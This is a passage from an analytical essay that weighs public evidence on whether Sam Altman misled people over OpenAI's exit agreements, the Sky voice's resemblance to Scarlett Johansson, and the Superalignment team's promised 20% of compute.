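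*OpenAI Fallout* argues, without relying on the documents, that Altman cannot have believed that nearly every former employee had agreed to keep quiet "for free". This has some force, because a chief executive who hears no criticism from hundreds of former colleagues might well wonder why. But it assumes that he knew nearly everyone had signed and that he had thought about what they got in return. Companies commonly offer severance pay in exchange for such promises, and he may have supposed that OpenAI did too.

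The papers stayed secret for about five years because they forbade people to mention them, so a shrewd person might have expected them never to leak. Some of Altman's defenders therefore made a poor argument when they said he was too shrewd to have approved papers that were bound to leak.

An earlier incident bears on both possibilities. According to a New Yorker passage quoted in Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and later co-founded its rival Anthropic, discovered late in a deal with Microsoft that somebody had added a provision letting Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with other organizations. When Amodei confronted Altman, Altman denied that the provision existed. Amodei read it aloud to him and then had another colleague confirm it. Altman says he does not remember this. If it happened as Amodei described, Altman either lied about the provision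 or did not know what was in one of his company's most important contracts. The second explanation would reflect poorly on his management, but it would make his 2024 denial more believable.

### What Altman had learned by April 2024

Kwon gave the fullest account of when OpenAI noticed the clause. In a message to employees that leaked to Vox, he wrote that it had been in place since 2019 and that "the team did catch this ~month ago", which would be the second half of April 2024. It is hard to believe that Kwon himself learned of it only then, because he signed a letter telling departing employees to sign or lose their units. He may have meant that the team had only then understood how the release, the ban on criticism and the threat worked together, or that it had only then come to see the clause as a problem.

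The date is also suggestive because Kokotajlo's departure had become known by 18 April, so the team's discovery came at about the time of the first known refusal. A reasonable guess is that the refusal caused the discovery, since people have little reason to look at a clause that everybody obeys. A chief executive would also be likely to hear that a researcher of some standing was prepared to forfeit a fortune rather than keep quiet.

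OpenAI kept using the old papers after that. *OpenAI Fallout* notes that one exit agreement Vox obtained, signed by Lightcap, is dated 29 April 2024. Mowshowitz also says the company noticed the problem in February and began updating its papers in April, which would make the delay longer than in Kwon's version. On either account, OpenAI knew about the problem for weeks but did not tell the former employees who were keeping silent because of it until after Vox had published.

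Whether Altman shares the blame for this depends on when he learned of the clause, which no public evidence establishes. His post shows that by 18 May he knew a team had been revising the papers for about a month, but he could have known this all month or heard it that morning. If he learned of the clause in April, "i did not know this was happening" was true only of the years before, and he would have misled his own staff by leaving out that he had known for weeks while new leavers were still receiving the old agreement.

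Altman's wording also favored the company in a smaller way. He wrote of a provision in "our previous exit docs", which readers would naturally take to mean documents OpenAI no longer used, but the company had issued one 19 days earlier.

### Whether the prior board knew of the clauses

Altman signed the holding company's papers seven months before his dismissal, while the prior board was in office. They are therefore one of the few 2024 revelations about the period covered by the board's charge. If he knew what was in them and kept it from the directors, he withheld something they had reason to care about, given their duty to the mission, because a company building a dangerous technology depends on people being willing to say when something is wrong.

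There is no public sign that Altman hid the clauses from the other directors or that he told them. Nobody has reported whether the board had to approve the papers that contained the clauses. If it did, the directors had the same chance as Altman to find them, and it would be unfair to accuse him of hiding them. Brockman and Sutskever, as employees, had more chance than the outside directors to hear how the company treated people who left. Holden Karnofsky, a director in earlier years, has confirmed that he did not sign an exit agreement. He was therefore free to talk, but this does not show what he knew.

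No director appears to have named the exit agreements as a reason for the dismissal. Toner and McCauley published an article in the Economist in late May 2024, but it is weak evidence on this point because Toner said they had written most of it before the scandal broke. The interview that Hetzner reported on 29 May is more informative. Vox had published the documents a week earlier, so an example involving them would have been topical and damaging, yet Toner's best-known example was still the launch of ChatGPT. The outside directors most likely learned about the clauses when everybody else did, in which case the clauses cannot have been part of the board's reasoning in 2023.

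### Todor Markov's declaration

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file a friend-of-the-court brief in Musk's lawsuit opposing the company's plan to move away from its nonprofit structure. One of them, the researcher Todor Markov, wrote in an attached declaration that Altman was "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the exit agreements and how involved he was in them (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

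Markov, who was one of the employees to whom Altman owed an explanation at the time, formally accused him of lying. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*, Markov reached that conclusion from a public "course of events" in which Altman denied knowing about the clause and documents with his signature then appeared. Futurism reports that Markov himself found out about the clause only in 2024. Nothing in these accounts suggests that he saw Altman discuss the agreements beforehand or heard him admit anything. His declaration is therefore an inference from the same signatures, not separate evidence that Altman knew.

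Markov had also gone to work for Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI and whose founders left OpenAI on bad terms. That is a reason to treat his claim with caution, but not to dismiss it, since people who lose faith in a company often go to a competitor. He also knew that OpenAI's lawyers would read the document, and he could have made his point in it without accusing his former chief executive of lying.

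The court never weighed Markov's accusation, so its refusal to accept the brief doesn't show whether the accusation was true. *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied* reproduces the footnote in which the judge refused the brief because it "contains factual assertions" and did not help with the legal issues she had to decide. At that stage, friends of the court are supposed to offer legal arguments, not testimony that the other side has had no chance to question.

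### How far the episode supports the charge

OpenAI misled its staff, and whether anyone was misled is the easiest of the four questions to answer in this episode. The company told new staff that they would have to sign a general release, then years later presented them with a far more demanding agreement. It also told them that their units had vested, while keeping the power to make those units worthless. It is harder to judge whether Altman's own post was misleading. He wrote that "Vested equity is vested equity, full stop", and the company seems to have kept that promise since, but the post did not fairly describe the documents in force on the day he wrote it.

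Altman was less personally involved than the headlines implied. As head of the company, he was responsible for the exit agreements, and he accepted that, but others wrote the letters and set the deadlines. Altman himself signed the holding company's papers and published the denial.

It is still unclear whether Altman knew. He had quite likely heard or read at some point that OpenAI could cancel vested units, since he signed the papers, the provision was unusual, and he had run the company for all five years of its existence. It is much less certain that he knew how his staff were using that power. His denial can be read as covering only its use, so knowing about the power would not necessarily make him a liar. At the least, he has admitted to careless ignorance, since he said that he did not know and should have.

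If Altman misled anyone, it was employees and former employees. Because they had legal rights and large sums at stake, they were entitled to the truth from him about the exit papers. But no one has shown that he told the directors anything false in this episode.

The episode is weak evidence for the charge that Altman misled the prior board, with a likelihood ratio somewhat above 1. A chief executive who habitually withholds awkward facts would be more likely than an honest one to issue a denial that was narrow, late and flattering to the company. But an honest, inattentive chief executive, advised by lawyers on a Saturday afternoon, could easily have written the same post. An email from before April 2024 in which somebody explained the threat to Altman would make the evidence much stronger, because it would rule out the innocent reading of his denial.

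## Did OpenAI copy Scarlett Johansson's voice, and did Altman mislead anyone about it?

Altman's honesty was publicly questioned again on 20 May 2024, two days after he denied knowing about the threats to departing employees' equity. The actress Scarlett Johansson said in a statement that he had asked her to voice ChatGPT, that she had declined, and that OpenAI had then used a voice "eerily similar" to hers. OpenAI almost certainly did not clone her voice, and it had hired the actress behind the disputed voice, which it called Sky, before Altman first approached Johansson. It is less clear whether anyone at the company wanted a voice like Johansson's, which matters because Altman replied that Sky "was never intended to resemble hers".

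### From the casting call to the withdrawal

In Spike Jonze's 2013 film *Her*, Johansson voices Samantha, an AI assistant with whom a lonely man falls in love, and never appears on screen. In September 2023, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a choice of five voices: Breeze, Cove, Ember, Juniper and Sky. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's blog post *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024). The company published the post when it withdrew Sky, and expanded it three days later.

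| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 May 2023 | OpenAI's casting agency issues a call for actors and receives more than 400 submissions within a week |
| June and July 2023 | The five chosen actors record their voices in San Francisco |
| 11 September 2023 | Altman speaks to Johansson about voicing ChatGPT; she declines a week later through her agent |
| 25 September 2023 | OpenAI releases the five voices, including Sky |
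| 10 May 2024 | Altman contacts Johansson's team and asks her to reconsider |
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI demonstrates a new model, GPT-4o, using Sky's voice; Altman posts the single word "her" on X |
| 15 May 2024 | OpenAI begins talks with Johansson's team about Sky |
| 19 May 2024 | OpenAI withdraws Sky |
| 20 May 2024 | Johansson publishes her statement and Altman replies |

After the demonstration, Johansson's lawyers wrote two letters to Altman and OpenAI asking exactly how the company had made Sky. Johansson said OpenAI then "reluctantly agreed" to take the voice down. OpenAI said it did so out of respect for her.

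The two sides also disagree about what Altman wanted from her. Johansson recalled an offer to voice "the current ChatGPT 4.0 system", which sounds like an offer to be its main or only voice. OpenAI says he wanted her as a sixth voice, alongside the five it had already recorded. If Johansson is right, Sky looks like a substitute for her, but by OpenAI's account the company would have released Sky even if she had accepted.

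OpenAI released Sky only a week after Johansson declined its first offer, and some people noticed the likeness then. Kanu (2024), a critic of OpenAI writing in the American Prospect, says reporters pointed it out that September. Johansson, however, called Sky "the newest system" and said that people had remarked on the likeness nine months after the first offer. The early release counts in OpenAI's favor, because a week is hardly long enough to find an actress, record her and build a voice from the recordings. It doesn't rule out a clone of Johansson's voice, which can take much less time to make.

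### What the casting records show

On 22 May, The Washington Post's *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show* (2024) gave the fullest account of how OpenAI cast the Sky voice. The casting flier asked for nonunion actors who sounded between 25 and 45 years old and had "warm, engaging [and] charismatic" voices. It did not ask for anyone who sounded like Johansson. OpenAI hired the Sky actress in June 2023, about three months before Altman first approached Johansson. The actress's agent, who spoke anonymously out of concern for her client's safety, told the newspaper the actress had confirmed that OpenAI never mentioned Johansson or *Her*. The agent also said the name Sky was meant to suggest a cool, airy and pleasant sound.

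The newspaper also heard brief recordings of the actress's first voice test, in which her natural voice sounded identical to Sky. This is the best evidence against cloning, because OpenAI had no need to build the voice from Johansson's films when it already had an actress who sounded exactly like that.

Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on how its models behave, told the Post that she had "kept a tight tent" around the project and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, its sole decision-maker. She said Altman was on a world tour during much of the casting and was not intimately involved. According to OpenAI's timeline, the outside casting team chose 14 actors from the submissions and narrowed that list further before OpenAI heard the team's favourites. Anyone who wanted a voice like Johansson's would therefore have had to influence the casting team's instructions or the final choice.

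The Post's evidence is less independent than its variety suggests. OpenAI supplied the documents after the newspaper asked questions, Jang worked there, and the actress was earning money from Sky because OpenAI had promised to pay the actors for as long as it used their voices. These ties are not a good reason to think the records are false, since forging a casting call and an audition while Johansson's lawyers were asking about both would have been very reckless. But OpenAI chose which documents to hand over and could easily have left out an awkward email. The records are therefore strong evidence that OpenAI held a casting call and hired the actress in June, but much weaker evidence that nobody there ever mentioned Johansson.

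They also concern only 2023. In its May 2024 demonstration, OpenAI used an updated version of Sky, which many people found flirtatious. The company says its voice actors had done additional work for GPT-4o's new abilities, but it has not said what directions they received. This work came after Johansson had refused, and it would have been an obvious opportunity for anyone at OpenAI who wanted ChatGPT to sound more like Samantha.

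### How similar the voices are

NPR, the American public radio network, asked a speech lab at Arizona State University to measure how closely Sky resembled Johansson's voice. Connecticut Public's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024) carries NPR's report. The researchers compared audio of Sky from OpenAI's demonstrations with the voices of about 600 professional actresses, using several AI models that measure how similar two voices are. Johansson's voice was closer to Sky than 98% of the others were.

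So about a dozen actresses were as close to Sky or closer. The models often rated Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell as more similar to Sky than Johansson was, and nobody suspects OpenAI of copying either of them. The researchers estimated that Sky and Johansson had vocal tracts (the throat, mouth and nose) of identical length. But Sky was slightly higher in pitch, slightly less breathy, and more expressive than Johansson is in *Her*, and far more expressive than she is in ordinary speech. Visar Berisha, who led the analysis, concluded that the voices were "similar but likely not identical".

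A chance resemblance to Johansson was more likely than the 1 in 50 that the 98% suggests, because OpenAI did not pick its actress at random. Its casting team was looking for a warm, charismatic voice, and many of the 600 would have failed that test. The ratings for Hathaway and Russell are also evidence against cloning, because a clone should normally match its source better than it matches other people. IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match between Scarlett Johansson’s real voice* (2024) reports that an expert's separate comparison found no match between Johansson's real voice and Sky.

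Johansson objected that Altman "would pursue a voice" so like hers and asked how OpenAI had made it. The theory that the company had cloned her voice to make Sky spread on social media, but she had not made that claim herself. The recordings and comparisons are good evidence against the theory, but they don't refute her complaint, because a company can hire an actress precisely for sounding like somebody else.

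### Whether anyone wanted the resemblance

OpenAI may have chosen or coached an actress to sound like Johansson, or it may merely have welcomed a chance resemblance. There is little evidence of deliberate imitation, which the agent and Jang both denied. Murati told NPR that she had not known what Johansson sounded like until people began comparing her with Sky. If that is true, Murati, who had the final say, cannot have chosen Sky for the likeness, though someone who advised her might have. Fortune (2024) also quotes her as saying that the voice was "not based on the movie or a sci-fi story".

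Altman's own remarks do not necessarily contradict her. In September 2023, at a conference held by the software company Salesforce, he named *Her* as his favourite film about AI. According to BGR, he said it had inspired OpenAI "certainly more than a little bit". Salesforce's record of the conversation shows him praising the film's idea of "a conversational language interface", which is a way of using a computer and not a particular sound. The film could have inspired the product without anyone using its star as a model for the voice.

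Altman's approaches to Johansson are harder to explain. Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer who spoke to the Post, asked why OpenAI would contact her just before the demonstration if it had never meant Sky to sound like her. There are at least three possible answers:

- **He wanted a star.** Johansson recalled Altman telling her that she could bridge the gap between technology companies and creative people, and that her voice would comfort those uneasy about AI. Her fame and her role in *Her* would be reasons enough to ask, whatever Sky sounded like.
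- **He was worried about the likeness.** Molla, in *OpenAI hired the actress who is not Scarlett Johansson*, suggests that Altman may have thought Sky so similar that OpenAI would get into trouble. In that case he knew of the resemblance but had not necessarily sought it.
- **He wanted ChatGPT to sound like Samantha.** He might then have tried to hire the original after his staff had found the closest available match.

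The first approach fits the wish for a star quite well. If OpenAI had secretly obtained a good imitation of Johansson's voice in June, it would have had less need of her in September, unless it wanted her permission as protection. The second approach is more suspicious. Altman could not have expected to record her in three days, and OpenAI says he was asking about a future voice, but it also says he told her team about the coming launch. He may have been recruiting a celebrity in the ordinary way, or trying to get her agreement before she heard the demonstration.

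Then he posted "her". Johansson thought he was insinuating that the similarity was intentional. Platformer's *OpenAI loses its voice* accused him of deliberately drawing his nearly three million followers' attention to the similarity while he was still trying to renegotiate with her. He could have meant only that people could now talk to a computer as the man in the film does, which would fit what he had praised the year before. But Johansson voices the computer in the film, and he had asked for her voice three days earlier. At the least, he was careless about whether people would think she had taken part.

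The post is reasonably good evidence that Altman welcomed the comparison with the film, but weak evidence that OpenAI had set out to imitate Johansson. Someone who had secretly commissioned an imitation of an actress and was waiting to hear whether she would license her voice would have had every reason not to mention the film. Altman seems either to have seen nothing to hide or not to have thought about it.

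### Why imitating a voice can be unlawful

California law protects well-known performers against some imitations of their voices. The leading case is *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In 1985 Ford's advertising agency wanted the singer Bette Midler for a car commercial, but her manager refused. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, who had been one of Midler's backup singers for ten years, played her Midler's recording of the song, and told her to sound as much like it as possible. Many friends later told Hedwig they had thought Midler was singing.

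The court ruled that Midler could sue under California's judge-made law. It held that sellers commit a wrong if they deliberately imitate a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product, but it expressly declined to outlaw every imitation. Midler could not rely on copyright, because nobody can copyright a voice, or on a California statute on the use of a person's voice, because the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's. Tom Waits won a similar case in 1992 over a snack commercial, as WIPO's *In the Courts* (2007) recounts.

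The resemblance to Johansson's case is obvious, and the judges even asked why Ford's agency had approached Midler if her voice was of no value to it. But the cases differ in two large ways. The agency hired its imitator, Hedwig, after Midler refused, while OpenAI hired its actress before asking Johansson. The agency also told Hedwig to imitate Midler, as company officials conceded at the later trial, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992), whereas OpenAI says the Sky actress was using her natural speaking voice. The judges in Midler's case did not have to decide whether a company "imitates" a star by hiring someone who happens to sound like her.

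Lawyers and industry figures still thought Johansson might win. Mitch Glazier, head of the Recording Industry Association of America, told the Post that she might have a strong case. Humphrey expected a jury would have to decide whether Sky was identifiable as Johansson, and he thought both approaches to Johansson and Altman's "her" post counted against OpenAI.

No lawsuit or settlement appears to have become public. In November 2025, von Keitz wrote in *Can celebrities lose the right to their voice?* that the issues "remain in dispute". TechRadar's August 2026 retelling, *When I heard the released demo, I was shocked*, ends with the lawyers' letters and the withdrawal of Sky. The two sides may have settled privately, or Johansson may have been satisfied once OpenAI withdrew the voice. A lawsuit would have let her lawyers demand OpenAI's internal messages and question under oath the people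 who chose Sky. Without one, most of the evidence about what those people intended has stayed with the company.

### Whether Altman's reply was true

In his reply to Johansson, Altman said that Sky's voice was not hers, which the audition recordings and the Arizona State comparison both support. He also said that OpenAI had cast Sky's voice actress before any contact with Johansson, which fits the dated records. His third claim, that nobody had meant Sky to resemble Johansson, is much harder to check because it concerns what other people were thinking.

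If Jang is right that Altman had little to do with the casting, he is less likely to have asked for an imitation, but he was also poorly placed to vouch for the intentions of those who chose the voice. He may have asked Murati and Jang and repeated what they told him. That would be reasonable, though it would have been more accurate to tell the public that he was relying on them. His claim was a lie only if he had wanted the resemblance or knew that somebody else had. NPR noted at the time that it was unknown whether he had privately told the casting team to take Johansson as an inspiration, and no public evidence appears to have settled this since. At a conference later that month, he repeated that Sky was not supposed to be her voice and apologised for "the confusion".

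The timing of the hiring also proves less than Altman's reply might suggest. It rules out the sequence in Midler's case, in which a company hires an imitator after a star turns it down. But someone could still have had Samantha in mind from the start, since the film was ten years old when the casting began.

OpenAI's first explanation was more misleading than Altman's reply. Fortune (2024) reported that the company said it was pausing Sky because it had "heard questions" about how it chose its voices, and that it denied Sky was an imitation of Johansson. It did not mention that Altman had tried to hire her. The following day, before Johansson published her statement, Jang told The Verge that OpenAI was talking to her team because "there seems to be some confusion". Someone who read only these statements would have thought Johansson had mistaken a stranger's voice for her own, and would not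 have known that she had turned Altman down and then hired lawyers. OpenAI added a mention of his first approach to its blog post on 22 May, after Johansson had revealed it.

This was a misleading omission, and Altman certainly knew the missing fact. But nobody has shown that he wrote or approved the explanation, and lawyers commonly advise companies to say as little as possible when a dispute may go to court. A company with an honest chief executive could easily have left out the same fact.

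Of the four questions used to judge each episode, the one about the audience weakens this case most. The people Altman might have misled were the public and Johansson, who had declined to work for OpenAI. He had a duty not to tell them falsehoods, but he did not owe them the full account that a chief executive owes his directors. He might have owed Johansson more if he had noticed in September 2023 that one of the recorded voices sounded like hers, because she would have needed to know that to judge his offer properly. Neither she nor OpenAI has said that he raised it.

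The Sky dispute therefore barely supports the charge that Altman misled the prior board. The public evidence of what he did is consistent with his being a fan of the film who wanted its star, posted carelessly and left the casting to his deputies. The casting, the first approach to Johansson and Sky's release all happened under that board, but none of them is among the directors' known complaints, and few boards would expect to be told how a product team chose a voice.

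## Did OpenAI break its promise of computing power for safety research?

In July 2023 OpenAI made a public promise, which many people understood as a pledge of 20% of its computing power to research on controlling AI far more capable than people. By May 2024 it had dissolved the team at the centre of that research, and people familiar with the team said it had never received anything close to that share. OpenAI very probably broke the promise as its own researchers understood it, although the wording is loose enough for the company to maintain that it has not. No public evidence shows that Altman never meant to keep the promise, but he later described it inaccurately, which is better evidence about his candour than the team's lack of computing power.

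### What OpenAI promised in July 2023

OpenAI made the pledge in *Introducing Superalignment*, a blog post about superintelligence alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend when the systems are much smarter than people. Companies were training chatbots by having people rate their answers, but nobody could reliably rate the work of a system far smarter than the rater. OpenAI formed the Superalignment team to find new methods within four years, and put Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, in charge. The team planned to build an automated researcher roughly as capable as a human one and use it to work out how to align more powerful systems.

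This plan needed a lot of computing power, which the industry calls compute, because OpenAI could run many copies of an automated researcher only if it had enough chips. Filan (2023) interviewed Leike about the plan that month in episode 24 of the podcast AXRP. Leike described the strategy as turning compute into alignment, and took the pledge as an assurance that the compute would be available.

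In July 2023, OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Leike told Wiblin, who interviewed him for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that summer, that "secured to date" meant everything OpenAI could already use plus everything it had ordered. The pledge did not cover later orders. The post gave no schedule for the four years.

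OpenAI also promised the compute for work on a problem rather than to a single team. It called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but expected "many teams to contribute". Before there was any dispute, Leike told Wiblin that the compute was "not necessarily for this particular team", since his researchers might develop a method and then hand it to another group that was better at running things at scale.

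Many people missed these limits. The South China Morning Post reported that the project would take a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, and Wiblin introduced it as getting more than 20% of the company's computational resources. *OpenAI launches superalignment taskforce* was deeply sceptical of the research plan but praised "a real and meaningful commitment of serious firepower". The New Yorker later put the pledge's possible value at more than a billion dollars.

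### Why the percentages need a base

The team did not know exactly what OpenAI had promised. Kahn's Fortune article, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), relied on half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. One of them said there had never been a clear way to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and then most of the total in the fourth.

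These readings are very far apart. Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023.

| What OpenAI might have meant | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the 100 units every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 20 units in all, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 20 units in all, mostly at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

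If OpenAI grows to 300 units, an even share of 5 units is only 1.7% of the total. A researcher could then complain that safety work was getting less than 2% of the company's compute even though OpenAI was keeping its pledge exactly. But if OpenAI had meant a fifth of the original 100 units every year, safety work should be getting 20 units, or 6.7% of the new total, and less than 2% would be a serious breach. A reported percentage is therefore of little use without its date and the total it refers to.

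As OpenAI's compute grows, delivering late also takes a smaller share of it. If OpenAI were running 3,000 units in the fourth year, handing over the last 17 would take less than 0.6% of that year's compute. The researchers would receive the promised amount, but they would have less time to use it, and the systems they were supposed to stay ahead of would be far more powerful.

A slow start could still have been reasonable. Leike told Wiblin in 2023 that none of the team's methods was ready to run at scale, and he told Filan that the work might need much less compute than OpenAI had set aside. If the researchers had left compute unused in the first year because they had nothing to run on it, it would have been unfair to accuse OpenAI of breaking its promise.

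### What the team received

Leike resigned in mid-May 2024, days after Sutskever announced his departure. On 17 May he explained on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). That day Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team and would fold its work into other research. According to Kahn, about 25 people were left on the team.

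Leike's complaint about compute was restrained. He wrote that in recent months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and was "sometimes" struggling for compute, which made crucial research harder and harder to do (CNN, 2024). In the posts that CNN and Fortune quoted, he did not mention the 20% or accuse OpenAI of breaking a promise.

Four days later, Kahn's sources did make that accusation, saying OpenAI had never set aside the promised compute. The team instead got a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers who needed more between budget meetings could ask for "flex" compute, meaning extra chips for new projects, but managers routinely turned the Superalignment team down. The team still published research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said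 the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

The refusals are more damaging to OpenAI than the small budget. The team kept asking for computing power, so OpenAI could not blame the small budget on a lack of requests. It also could not say that the team had used up its share and wanted more, because the team's total stayed far below any 20% threshold.

In April 2026 the New Yorker reported that the team actually got between 1% and 2% of the company's compute, according to four people who had worked on it or closely with it (quoted by thezvi). A researcher on the team added that most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, "with the worst chips". If so, the percentage may overstate the team's share of the company's computing power, because older chips generally do less work per hour than new ones.

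The magazine reported that the researchers believed OpenAI was reserving its better hardware for work that made money, and that OpenAI disputes this. As quoted, the denial seems to apply to the researchers' explanation for the shortage and not necessarily to the 1% to 2%. OpenAI did not respond when Kahn asked for comment in 2024. The company could settle the question by publishing what it spent on the work, but it does not appear to have done so.

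The accounts are fairly strong evidence of a shortage, but not as strong as ten independent witnesses would be, because the team was small, the same people may have spoken to both publications, and colleagues who leave a failed project often come to share one version of what went wrong. Kahn's sources asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs or their vested equity, even though Altman had promised three days earlier that OpenAI would never take vested equity away.

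The 1% to 2% does not by itself prove a breach, because the amount depends on the base. In the invented example, it comes to 1 or 2 units if the base is the 100 units of July 2023, well below an even yearly share of 5. If the base is the 300 units of a larger OpenAI, it comes to 3 to 6 units, which is about right. For 2% to reach 5 units, OpenAI would have to be running at least 250. The 100 units already include chips that it had only ordered, so within ten months it would have had to be running two and a half times its entire stock and order book. That would be very fast growth, and even then OpenAI would have met only an undemanding reading of the pledge.

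Taken literally, the promise can still be kept until July 2027, and other teams' work on the problem counts towards it. But OpenAI said it was dedicating the compute, which normally means setting it aside, and according to Kahn's sources it never did so. It then dissolved the team, which it had called its "chief basic research bet", with more than three of the four years left. Someone who joined the team because of the pledge could justifiably say that OpenAI broke it.

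### When the shortage began

Five of Kahn's sources supported Leike's account and said the problems had grown worse after the fight between Altman and the board in November 2023. Another disputed this and said the team had been short of compute from the start. Both accounts could be partly true, since the team's compute could have been inadequate from the start and then been reduced, but they lead to different conclusions about the promise.

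If the trouble came mostly after November, OpenAI may have meant what it said and then changed its priorities. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman and never returned to work at the company after Altman's reinstatement. The sources said he was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute. They attributed the trouble to the loss of this advocate rather than to Altman's side punishing Sutskever's researchers. This explanation still reflects badly on OpenAI, because the researchers would not have needed a co-founder to argue for compute every quarter if the company had really set it aside.

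If the shortage began in July 2023, it is harder to believe that anyone at OpenAI had planned to keep the promise. A company that intends to give a project a fifth of its chips would normally decide which chips to provide, and when, before or soon after announcing it, but no such plan has become public.

### Who made the promise and who refused the requests

Altman was more involved in creating the Superalignment team than he apparently was in casting Sky. According to the New Yorker passage in thezvi's newsletter, over several meetings in the spring of 2023 he stopped talking about endowing a prize and argued for an in-house team instead. It is not clear who chose the 20% figure. Leike told Filan that "we" wanted a number large enough to show that OpenAI was serious, but not so large that people would doubt the company could follow through and still build leading models.

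Other executives refused the requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Kahn's sources said that Murati was among those who made the decisions. Kahn does not name Altman among them. Altman probably knew that the team had far less than a fifth of the compute, because chips were among the company's scarcest resources and a chief executive would normally know roughly how they were divided. He may well not have known how often McGrew was turning down individual requests.

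Murati's reported answer to Leike is the most suggestive evidence that OpenAI never meant to keep its promise. According to the New Yorker, when Leike complained to her, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If she already thought so in July 2023 and had told Altman, he let the company make a promise he had reason to believe it would not keep. But she may have reached this view only later, after seeing how much compute OpenAI's products needed, and nobody has reported that she warned Altman beforehand.

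Leike told the magazine that "it was a pretty effective retention tool". He apparently meant that the team and its pledge persuaded people worried about AI's dangers to stay at OpenAI. In 2023 he had cited the pledge to Wiblin as a sign that OpenAI was serious, pointing out that nobody had forced the company to make it. He did not mention another motive then, which was that OpenAI wanted to keep its safety researchers and attract new ones. The blog post containing the pledge ended by inviting people to apply for jobs.

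However, the remark describes an effect that an honest promise would also have had. Companies often announce generous research budgets partly to please their staff, and then provide the money. Leike also made the remark after resigning in frustration, so it is better evidence of how he had come to see the pledge than of what Altman intended when OpenAI made it.

### An insincere promise or an abandoned one

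The pledge was a lie only if OpenAI did not mean to keep it when it made it. Thezvi is sure that it did not, and heads his discussion "Superalignment Was Always Fake". He argues that OpenAI came up with the promise itself, benefited when people acted on it, failed to deliver, and then told them that it had never been realistic. This fairly describes how badly OpenAI treated the researchers, but it does not establish what anyone intended in July 2023, because OpenAI would have looked just as bad if it had been sincere at first.

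There is some evidence that the pledge was sincere. Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, made the project his main research focus, and he is unlikely to have endorsed a pledge he knew was false. Leike thought at the time that the company could manage 20%. If the two people who led the project believed in the pledge, Altman could have believed in it too, although he knew more than Leike did about how much computing power the company's products would need.

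The evidence fits carelessness at least as well as deceit. OpenAI seems to have announced an impressive 20% without deciding what it was a percentage of, when it would deliver the compute, or who would have to give up compute to provide it. An executive might make a vague promise because he means to break it, or because he is in a hurry and has not thought it through. Records from the summer of 2023 might show which it was. A budget with a line for the 20% would suggest that OpenAI tried to keep the promise, while a message from before the announcement saying that the company could not spare that much compute would suggest that it did not.

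### How OpenAI described the pledge in 2024

Altman and Brockman responded to Leike's resignation with a joint post, thanking him and writing that OpenAI had to "keep elevating" its safety work as its models improved. Kahn describes them as favouring tests of the models the company was then building over theoretical work on controlling much more powerful ones. The parts of the post he quotes do not address the missing compute.

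On 21 May, the day Kahn's article appeared, OpenAI (2024) published a safety update for an international summit in Seoul. It listed ten safety practices but did not mention the 20%. OpenAI also wrote in it that safety work "has always happened across OpenAI", which became the basis of the company's answer that summer.

Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii and four colleagues asked Altman in a letter (U.S. Senate, 2024) whether OpenAI still planned to honour its commitment. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that it would, NDTV reported. He also said that OpenAI had always intended the compute for safety efforts across the company, not just for one team. Altman made a similar statement, worded differently, in a post that Dataconomy (2024) reproduces.

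| Statement | Share of what | Over what period | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, July 2023 | 20% of the compute secured to date | Four years | Superintelligence alignment |
| The senators' question, summer 2024 | 20% of OpenAI's computing resources | Not stated | Research on AI safety |
| Kwon's reply, summer 2024 | At least 20% of the resources OpenAI had secured | Several years | AI safety across the company |
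| Altman's post, 1 August 2024 | "At least 20% of the computing resources" | Not stated | "Safety efforts across the entire company" |

OpenAI's answer was accurate on one point, since the company had never promised the compute to the Superalignment team alone. Kwon described a pledge about superintelligence alignment as one about AI safety in general, but the senators had already done the same.

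But when Kwon and Altman repeated the pledge, they replaced its purpose with a much broader one. The 2023 post expressly separated the new effort from OpenAI's existing work on making products such as ChatGPT safer and preventing their misuse. Leike told Filan that other teams had taken over aligning current models, and that this work probably occupied more than a hundred people. If those teams' compute counted too, OpenAI might reach 20% without giving any extra compute to the problem it had promised to solve.

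OpenAI's idea of safety work was broad enough to allow this. In the May update, the company partly credited the improved safety of its models to "building smarter models", which make fewer factual errors. That may be true, but if OpenAI counted this work as safety spending, it could include much of what it would have done anyway.

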